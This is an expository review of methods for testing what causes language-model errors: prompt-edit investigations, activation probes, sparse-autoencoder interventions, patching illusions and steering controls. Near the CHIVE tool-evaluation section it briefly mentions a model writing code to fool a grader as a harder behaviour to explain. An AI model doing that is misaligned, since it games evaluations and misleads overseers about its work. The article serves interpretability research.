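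2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. This question then stays fixed.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find what drives the behaviour. After each edit, the model under study answers 30 more times, and another model applies the fixed question to every response.
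4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Each investigation yields a written explanation and up to four claims about particular edits. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the explanation as ground truth. Each claim is that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, label it false if the change was at most 15, and discard it otherwise.

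A wide gap between the thresholds makes sense with samples of 30. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the two measured rates will differ by less than about 25 points 95% of the time. A change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be noise. A change below 15 points is less conclusive, because an edit that really cuts a rate from 50% to 20% would show a change of 15 points or less about one time in ten. A "false" label means the experiment found no large effect, but a smaller one may still exist.

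### The randomNum error

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It treated `max` as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, Gemma made this error in 1 of 30 responses.

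Karvonen and colleagues report the results for several other names:

| Parameter names | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` (original) | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

The error is common when both names suggest the limits of a range and fairly rare when only one does. Testing several names gives much more convincing evidence than the single change to `a` and `b`, which might have worked because of something peculiar to those letters.

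The agent also tested other explanations. Removing the rest of the script left the error rate at 93%, so the surrounding code was not responsible. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters do only reduced it to 73%. These results partly serve as a paraphrase baseline, because they show that the error persists after fairly large changes to the prompt. The agent then tested the hypothesis that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to seem helpful. Explicitly asking for bugs lowered the error rate to 43%. CHIVE's report lists this hypothesis as refuted, which seems too strong given that the request halved the errors.

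The fixed question has a weakness too, because it counts a response as free of the error whether the response gives the correct range or no range. An edit that merely stopped Gemma from mentioning the range would therefore appear to fix the error.

### The relatedReviews error

*Sample binary causal claims*, a set of 20 claims from CHIVE, describes another coding error. A user pasted the code for a film database built with Django, a Python toolkit for websites, and asked how to see the reviews connected to a film. The code names the relevant field `relatedReviews`. In 22 of 30 responses, the model instead wrote `related_reviews`, which follows the usual Python style but would make the program fail. After the agent changed the field's name to `xyzFooBar` in the prompt, the model wrote `related_reviews` in none of the 30 responses.

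The drop to zero is weak evidence about what caused the original error, because a model asked about `xyzFooBar` has little reason to write `related_reviews` whatever the cause. The model also copied the nonsense name exactly and never changed it to something like `xyz_foo_bar`. This is more informative, because it suggests that the model converts a name only when it is made of recognisable words.

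The agent tested several other hypotheses about the error, which occurred 73% of the time with the original prompt:

- **The style of the surrounding names.** Converting all the other field names to the underscore style left the rate at 57%. The agent rejected this hypothesis, and a fall of 16 points is within the noise for samples of 30.
- **A general habit with Python names.** When the same field belonged to an ordinary Python class, the model copied its name correctly about 100% of the time. The agent rejected this one too.
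- **A habit that instructions cannot override.** Telling the model to use the exact field names reduced the error to 13%, so the agent rejected this as well.
- **Other labels in the field's definition.** Two labels there contain the word "reviews". Removing them reduced the error to 47%, and the agent counted them as a partial cause.

The model also copied the name correctly when the field held a different kind of data, so the error seems specific to fields that link films to other records in a particular way.

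Telling the model to use the exact names cut the error rate by 60 points, easily enough for a causal claim to count as true. But the absence of that instruction hardly explains why the model used `related_reviews` instead of the name in the prompt. An edit can remove an error by removing its cause or by counteracting it, and the error rate alone does not show which happened.

### Filtering out confounded edits

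The test with an ordinary Python class also shows how easily an edit can change more than intended. The model's code refers to a `processor` instead of a film, so the edit apparently changed the example's subject as well as removing Django.

Karvonen and colleagues use language models as judges to filter their claims. They first remove claims with vague explanations, such as attributing a character's name to an unspecified combination of story elements. A judge then compares the original and edited prompts without seeing the result, describes the difference, and flags the edit as confounded if it changed more than one thing. This removes about a tenth of the claims. In a separate check, an agent receives only a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and writes and runs its own version. About 90% of the results replicate. After all the filters and balancing the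 numbers of true and false claims, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma remain.

A judge can easily detect that an edit changed an extra line, but it may miss that the new word is also rarer than the old one. Having an agent rewrite the edit helps because an accidental change in the first version is unlikely to recur in the second.

### Predicting the result without running the edit

If tools that read a model's activations can identify causes, they should help predict what an edit to the prompt will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with predictors, which are language models that take the original conversation and a claim and estimate the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations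 in words; or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

None of the tools helped. The table shows AUROC for the claims about Gemma, on the scale where guessing scores 50:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
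| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

The result was the same for a second model under study, and changing the number of tool calls made no difference.

The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three. The predictor had to infer causes from concepts that appeared together, which is correlational evidence, and this could mislead it. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". Gemma had copied this default value from elsewhere in the prompt, and the behaviour disappeared when the agent changed the value. The predictor concluded instead that Gemma had thought of a celebrity,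 because the autoencoder's descriptions included famous streamers and xQc is one.

The test covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment itself. They note that most of the behaviours were simple and that the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. For now, they advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

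### A real effect with the wrong explanation

An edit can have a large effect and still mislead a researcher about the cause. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, studied answers in which a model states a wrong fact and then builds on it. A common explanation is that the model has learned the correct information but, after stating the wrong fact, continues with text that fits it. If this is right, correcting the first wrong fact should let the model use the information it has learned.

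They asked three models 200 SimpleQA questions and found 111 answers of this kind. They cut each answer off at the first wrong fact, inserted the correct one and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, which seems to confirm the explanation.

Two controls contradict it. In the first, Sadi and colleagues inserted a different wrong fact. Of the 97 answers that the models continued in both versions, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong fact. The difference is not statistically significant, and even allowing for chance, the correct fact is unlikely to have been better by more than about 5 percentage points. In the second control, the researchers asked each question again from scratch. The models gave the correct answer for only 2 of the 111, so they could hardly have known the truth and suppressed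 it.

Sadi and colleagues suggest that the later errors fell because any replacement may break the chain of claims that the original fact supported. Alternatively, some of the later errors may have been separate inventions that a fresh continuation happens to produce less often. This second possibility quite likely explains part of the drop, because they selected original answers in which further claims followed the mistake but did not select the new continuations in this way. Some improvement was therefore to be expected whatever they inserted. Shorter continuations do not explain the drop, since the median length was 28 or 29 words in every version.

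The original explanation could still be right for facts that a model has learned. These questions were too obscure to test that, and one small model, ALLaM-2-7B, supplied 72 of the 111 answers.

### Changing the architecture instead of the prompt

In their other study, Sadi and colleagues intervened on the model's design by comparing five pairs of small language models, each with one Pythia model and one Mamba model. Pythia uses attention, which lets a model draw directly on any earlier word in the text. Mamba uses a state-space design, which carries forward a running summary instead. The models in each pair learned from the same text, split it into tokens in the same way and were about the same size.

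Sadi and colleagues first gave 200 SimpleQA questions to the largest pair of models, which have 2.8 billion parameters each. Each model got 3 right, and Sadi and colleagues concluded that removing attention does not change the failure to recall facts. However, both scores were so close to zero that the test had little chance of showing a difference (a floor effect), and they accept that attention might play a smaller role in recall.

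As a baseline for their main experiment, they tested every model on 111 easier facts, such as national capitals, and Mamba recalled more of them than Pythia in all five pairs. In the largest pair, Mamba scored 103 and Pythia 95. Mamba-790M scored 97 and Pythia-1B scored 27. The format of the prompt may explain some of this gap, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that architecture makes no difference to recall.

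In the main experiment, Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones and then asked about that fact. In an easier pilot, the two largest models had both repeated the falsehood on all 72 items. To avoid this ceiling effect, the main experiment used longer texts and harder facts. The table leaves out the smallest pair of models, which often failed to read the planted statement at all.

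| Pair | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M | 646 of 666 | 427 of 666 |
| Pythia-1B and Mamba-790M | 653 of 666 | 542 of 666 |
| Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B | 648 of 666 | 186 of 666 |
| Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B | 650 of 666 | 566 of 666 |

When the planted statement was true and the model had not known the fact before, Mamba-790M answered correctly on 14 of 14 items and Mamba-2.8B on 7 of 8. Poor reading of the text therefore seems unlikely to explain why Mamba repeats planted falsehoods less often than Pythia. Mamba's greater knowledge doesn't explain the gap either. On longer texts about facts that the largest Pythia and Mamba models both knew, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 items and Mamba on 210.

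The architecture therefore moderates the effect of a false statement in the prompt on the answer. But swapping architectures is also a compound treatment, because Pythia and Mamba differ in other parts of the network and in some training settings. The result applies to the two model families, not to attention alone.

### What a successful edit shows

If an edit changes the error rate by more than harmless rewording does, the researcher can claim that changing this text causes a change in how often this model answers these prompts incorrectly. Karvonen and colleagues use the word "explanation" only for such causal claims about inputs and outputs, not for claims about the model's internal computation.

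CHIVE's report on `randomNum` goes further, stating that the names `max` and `min` create an expectation that overrides Gemma's own reasoning. Gemma often worked through the steps of the function correctly before stating the wrong range, but there are at least two possible explanations for the error. Gemma may have represented the correct upper limit internally and then given more weight to the names. Or it may have completed a familiar phrase about numbers "between min and max" without using its earlier steps.

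Both accounts predict that renaming the parameters will fix the error, so the experiment with `a` and `b` cannot distinguish them. Their predictions about Gemma's activations differ. If the first account is right, the activations should contain the correct limit when Gemma states the range, and strengthening it should make the error less common.

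## Testing a cause by changing the model's activations

One possible explanation for an error is that Gemma represents the correct upper limit of `randomNum` and then overrides it. Researchers can test an explanation like this by first looking for the limit in the model's activations, then changing it there and seeing whether the error rate changes. The first step is much easier, and many studies stop there because a signal that predicts errors already looks like an explanation.

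### Why a readable signal may go unused

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which a signal is readable but has no effect. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe could read x perfectly from either h₁ or h₃, but only h₃ carries x to the output. Changing h₁ never changes the output because its weight is zero.

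Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether information that probes can read is associated with better behaviour. They trained probes on the activations of 32 open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to reconstruct each sentence's grammatical structure, meaning which word depends on which. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

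If the probes detect the structure that the models use, models with better probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. But accuracy on BLiMP rose by only about 0.13 percentage points for each point of the main probe's score, which could be due to chance, and did not rise at all with another probe's score. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, probe scores predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the nouns they refer to. That result may also be due to chance, because a control probe trained on word meanings instead of grammar also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

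Agarwal and colleagues also looked at difficult pairs that depend on a single link, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of four sets, for most models, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time.

This study is itself correlational, and the models' overall BLiMP scores varied so little that there was not much difference for probe accuracy to predict. Models may well use grammatical structure, but a probe's accuracy poorly predicts how many grammatical errors a model makes.

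SAE features have the same limitation. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. The two sets generally overlapped a good deal. To test whether the shared features affected the answer, they ablated them and measured how far the answer's probability fell. When the overlap was above the median, the fall was also above the median in 54% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

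### From predicting errors to changing features

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) took SAE features that predict errors and changed them one at a time. They studied the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on eight multiple-choice datasets: CommonSenseQA, TruthfulQA, HaluEval, Wiki-FACTOR, Med-HALT, MMLU, SciQ and FEVER. The average error rate across the datasets was 56.2% for the smaller model and 41.4% for the larger one.

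Multiple-choice questions allow a finer measure than right or wrong. A model gives every answer letter a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The margin is

m = z_correct − z_wrong,

where z_correct is the logit of the correct letter and z_wrong is that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. The model answers correctly when m is positive. An intervention can shift the margin without changing the answer.

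Classifiers using up to 1,000 of the features at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. With features from the question's text, the AUROC was only 0.569, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A feature can predict errors because of the test's format. For example, it may respond to layouts that the model handles badly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented each question in three layouts and four answer orders, and scored every feature on four possible artifacts:

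- how much its activation depends on which letter marks the correct answer;
- how much it depends on the layout of the prompt;
- how much it changes when the answers are in a different order;
- how closely it follows the topic, length or wording of the text.

The researchers ranked the features on each score and rejected any that ranked in the top fifth on at least one. This screen, along with rules about how often a feature is active and how consistently it predicts errors, reduced the candidates from 81,304 to 2,205. From the 300 best of these, they chose 55 with a large estimated effect on the margin.

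The screen may also remove real causes of errors. If a model answers a question correctly in one order and wrongly in another, the cause of that error must vary with the order, and this counts against that cause on the third score. A preference for a particular letter also causes errors in multiple-choice tests. The later results therefore apply to causes that have little to do with format.

To change a feature, Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited the activations at each chosen token:

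r′ = r + (τ − a)d

Here r is the list of activations at that token, d is the feature's direction, a is the feature's current strength and τ is its new strength. The researchers tried five values of τ: zero, which removes the feature; the feature's average strength; and a plus one, two or four standard deviations. They applied each edit to up to ten test prompts on which the feature was especially active. As a control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were also active on the test prompts.

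### Large pushes and few corrections

The table gives the results by the part of the prompt that the researchers edited. HalluSAE is another way of selecting features.

| Features and position | Edits | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Mean margin change | Mean absolute margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | +0.002 | 0.158 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | −0.001 | 0.135 |
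| Selected, answer options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | −0.005 | 0.216 |
| Random, answer options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | −0.004 | 0.159 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | +0.016 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | +0.007 | 0.237 |
| HalluSAE, last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | −0.275 | 1.760 |

Shifts towards the correct answer cancel shifts away from it in the mean margin change, but not in the mean absolute change, which ignores their direction. Editing the selected features at question positions produced a mean change of almost zero and a mean absolute change of 0.158. A typical edit therefore raised or lowered the odds of the correct letter against its strongest rival by a factor of about 1.17, and the increases and decreases roughly balanced.

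Editing the selected features over the question and answer options together corrected 0.189% of the answers that were initially wrong, compared with 0.058% for random features. The difference is statistically significant, but the calculation counts each combination of a feature and a prompt five times, once for each edit. The 35 corrections from selected features came from 14 of 8,256 combinations (0.17%), and the 8 from random features came from 8 of 5,709 (0.14%). Corrections from selected features tended to recur across several edits of the same feature, but they occurred in only a slightly larger share of combinations.

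The same edits to selected features also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones, so the error rate did not fall. The effects of these edits kept the same direction across layouts and answer orders no more often than the effects of editing random features. After an adjustment for edit size, the selected features still moved the margin more than random ones at the answer options, but the difference was no longer clear at the question.

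Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features influence the competition between answers but are not the mechanism of the errors. That seems right for each feature separately, but if an error has several redundant causes, changing only one of them would not remove it.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2026. The adapted version selects features by their estimated effect on the answer at the last token, then trains a classifier to recognise wrong answers. Its AUROC was 77.5, but classifiers built from randomly chosen features reached 76.1. Of the 711 features that the HalluSAE classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) failed the artifact screen in every setting in which the classifiers used them. The screen ranks features against one another and fails any that come in the top fifth on at least one of four scores, so between 20% and 80% of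 all features must fail in any one setting. The HalluSAE classifiers' 95.5% is well above that range.

Editing HalluSAE's features moved the margin about seven times as far as editing random features at the same position, but it did not correct significantly more answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because HalluSAE's features were typically active on 58% of prompts and the random ones on about 0.1%. Still, features can predict a model's errors and strongly affect its preferences without offering a way to reduce those errors.

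### The dormant pathway

An intervention can also mislead when it produces the expected answer. In the tiny network from Makelov and colleagues, suppose that x is 1 and a researcher patches in hidden values from a run where x is 5. The hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (1, 0, 1) in the original run and (5, 0, 5) in the other. Patching h₃ correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching h₁ has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching h₂ has no effect because it is zero in both runs.

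However, patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch puts half of the change into h₂. No ordinary input activates h₂, but the patch does, and h₂ then affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. A researcher who tested only the combined direction would conclude that the network uses it to carry x.

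Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word, using information about which name came first. They searched for this information using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the expected change in the answer. They searched layer 8, both in the MLP, a part of the layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to.

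Their main score is how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the model on average prefers the other name.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
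| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that later computation ignores, the direction lost most of its effect, so they concluded that its patch had worked through a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they regard it as genuine.

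Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They interpreted the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any relevant structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their main score by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that removes half the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer on its own.

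Wu and colleagues also argued that the test rejects sound directions. They calculated that h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect in the tiny network when its disconnected part is removed. That figure depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than the standard patching formula requires. At the required length, both h₃ and the misleading direction keep their full effect without their disconnected parts. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network this small, so the example is only weak evidence for either side.

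The more important result is that replacing the MLP's entire activation did not shift the answer the expected way. So in ordinary runs, the MLP either doesn't pass on the order of the names or cancels out its own contribution. In either case, the direction that DAS found is a poor explanation of the model's normal answers.

### How often trained searches exploit side effects

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how readily DAS uses dormant pathways by planting some in four language models. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway accounted for most of the model's choice in 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches.

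Natural models seem to contain fewer such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on later neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches on a grammar task did, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Their check is unreliable for pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so the true figures could be higher.

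In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied a different warning sign, a learned part of the activations that has a larger effect than the whole. They prove that if a state is split into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, patching one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

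By this standard, both directions that Makelov and colleagues learned have inflated effects, including the one they regard as genuine. So a direction isn't necessarily false because its effect is larger than that of the whole activation. A direction can also be misleading without having an inflated effect. In the tiny network, changing the misleading direction moves the output from 1 to 5, the same as changing the whole hidden layer.

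### Perturbations of the same size

Any large enough change to a model's activations can affect its answers. If ablating a "date" feature raises the error rate, this may be because the model lost information about dates, or because any change of that size would make it less accurate.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these possibilities in image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its average, which amounts to adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. Then they added the same numbers in shuffled order. This shuffled change had the same size and was made at the same place, but it no longer matched what the block had computed.

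On 50,000 images, removing a block from a MambaVision model did almost the same damage as the shuffled version. Averaged over its blocks, the difference was probably less than 0.05 percentage points, compared with average damage of 0.34 points. In DeiT-Small, another image model, removing some blocks did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled version, so the method can detect the loss of specific information. There was less room for a difference in MambaVision because removing any one block did little harm.

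Interventions on language models have often passed similar tests. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the shared features substantially lowered the probability of the answer, while ablating other features with a matched total size hardly changed it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with random directions of the same size, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts equally. The steering directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on the study's scale, compared with 0.001 for the random directions and near zero for the other two controls.

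Steering a model in a random direction can have a sizeable effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at another. The study's chosen directions still moved the outcome 18 to 34 points further than the random one, so its main finding holds. Comparing the chosen directions only with no steering would have given the wrong effect size.

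A random direction can also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with directions that represent a task. In a Llama model, the intended direction had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, three non-random comparison directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67, above the intended direction's 0.54. A random direction scored only 0.18, so using it as the only control would have suggested that the effect was specific to the intended direction. By the same reasoning, a researcher who ablates a "date" feature should compare it with a "person" feature as well as with a random one.

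### A lower error rate for an unintended reason

An intervention can also lower the error rate by changing the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a method for improving mathematical reasoning in many languages. The method is based on the idea that information about a problem's language interferes with reasoning in a model's middle layers. It estimates the directions in which activations differ between translations of the same problem, then weakens those directions in the middle layers and strengthens them near the output.

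They tested variants of this method on Qwen2.5-7B with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Besides accuracy, they measured fidelity (the share of responses in the problem's language) and joint accuracy (the share that are both correct and in that language).

| Intervention | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
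| One direction, full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

With ten directions, the error rate fell by about 3 percentage points, which seems to support the idea that language information was interfering. But the model answered almost a fifth of the problems in the wrong language. If those answers count as failures, performance fell by almost 9 points.

Punglia and colleagues then changed the prompt instead of the activations. They kept each problem in its original language but replaced the worked examples and the cue for the answer with English or Chinese versions. Across the nine other languages, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.78 points with English and 3.42 with Chinese, while fidelity fell by 65 and 95 points respectively. Getting the model to switch to a language it handles better is therefore enough to produce a gain of about the same size. Such a switch is a likely explanation for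 the ten-direction result, though this doesn't prove that the intervention worked in the same way.

The edit with one direction improved joint accuracy by 1.60 points, which switching language can't explain. But it was the best of 37 configurations, so some of the gain may be luck. The claim that removing language information helps is also weakened because new probes could still identify the language almost perfectly after the researchers removed the estimated directions. On another model, GLM-Z1, English examples combined with an instruction to answer in the problem's language raised both accuracy and fidelity, so better reasoning is evidently compatible with using the right language.

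### Causal features on unfamiliar questions

Despite these pitfalls, knowing which features have a causal role can help to predict errors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The five tasks were indirect object identification (IOI, the task with Mary and John), judging whether a price lies between two bounds (PriceTag), recalling facts about entities (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and following instructions (UnlearnHP). For each task they also prepared two kinds of unfamiliar prompt, for example with typing errors, another language or distracting text. Half of the answers in each test were wrong, and the aim was to predict which ones.

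Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses intermediate results that earlier interventions located in the activations. In the IOI task, for example, the model has to compute whether the correct name came first or second. The method copies this result from a new prompt into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly, and checks whether the answers change as they should. If they don't, the model probably failed to compute the result on the new prompt, so the method predicts an error. A second method, value probing, trains a probe to read the intermediate result and predicts an error when the probe's confidence is low.

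Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to recognise correct answers. The table shows AUROC on one kind of unfamiliar prompt from each task. It gives only the best of the four confidence measures.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency format | 63.1 | 62.7 | 85.6 |
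| IOI, another language | 76.7 | 60.7 | 99.7 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 73.9 | 85.8 | 93.1 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 77.0 | 69.4 | 81.0 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 73.9 | 64.8 | 77.2 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, but its advantage was much less consistent on familiar prompts. On familiar PriceTag prompts, the probe at the last token scored 95.5 and counterfactual simulation 90.7. The probe's score fell to 62.7 when the currency format changed, presumably because it had learned clues that went with correct answers only in the original format. On familiar MMLU questions, plain confidence scored 81.0 and counterfactual simulation 78.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that MMLU's many subjects share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of how a model answers them.

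The method also needs more prior knowledge than a probe. On PriceTag with a new currency format, it scored 85.6 when the researchers specified which words count as each answer. A simpler version that used only the probabilities of the first few words scored 62.4, no better than the model's confidence. Value probing needs less computation than counterfactual simulation but was generally less accurate.

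Huang and colleagues located the intermediate results with DAS, which can find misleading directions. Their success in predicting errors on unfamiliar prompts is some evidence against this problem, because a direction that worked only through a side effect of patching would be unlikely to predict the model's own errors there. In general, the better a direction reproduced the expected effects of an intervention, the better it predicted errors.

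Some representations in early layers were exceptions, because they strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Changing one of these representations could easily cause an error, but the errors the model makes on its own probably arise in later layers.

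## Why an intervention can fail although the cause is real

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model's internal representation of "this question asks for a date" causes its errors on date questions. The researcher tries to remove the representation, but the error rate stays at 40% instead of falling as the hypothesis predicted. This failed intervention, or null result, may mean that the representation has nothing to do with the errors. But an intervention on a real cause can also leave the error rate unchanged, and researchers can check for most of the ways this can happen.

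### The suspected cause did not change

The simplest possibility is that the intervention did not change the suspected cause. A manipulation check is a separate measurement of whether it did. For a rewritten prompt, the check can be to ask someone who has not seen the original what kind of answer the new question calls for. Checking is harder inside a model because the activations can hold the same information in several places. For example, after Punglia and colleagues tried to remove information about a problem's language, new probes could still identify the language almost perfectly.

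In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned this check into two scores. They studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT should prefer "opens" to "open" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The intervention targets the subject's number (singular or plural) and should leave the number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged.

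After each intervention, Canby and colleagues ran two validation probes on the altered activations, one for the subject's grammatical number and one for the other noun's. They trained these probes on different sentences from those used to build the interventions. They chose sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated, because otherwise the subject probe might have learned to rely partly on the other noun. On unaltered activations, the probes were right 99.4% of the time for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

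Completeness is how fully the intervention changes its target. Let P̂ be the probabilities that the validation probe gives after the intervention, and P* the probabilities it would give if the intervention had worked perfectly. For an intervention that replaces one value with another,

c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*),

where δ is the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the intervention should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

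An intervention that removes the property should leave the probe with nothing to go on, so P* is an even split between the k possible values:

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(P̂, P*).

The extra factor, which is 2 when there are two values, makes completeness range from 0 to 1. If a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, that is 0.3 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

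Selectivity is how little the intervention changes anything else. It compares the probe's probabilities for the other property before the intervention (Q) and after it (Q̂):

s = 1 − δ(Q̂, Q) / m,

where m is the largest distance possible from Q. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, then m is 0.9 and selectivity is about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the averages of the two scores, C and S, into reliability, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of zero.

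The table shows six methods in BERT's final layer, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | What it does to the property | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces it, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
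| PGD | Replaces it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes it, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it, using linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

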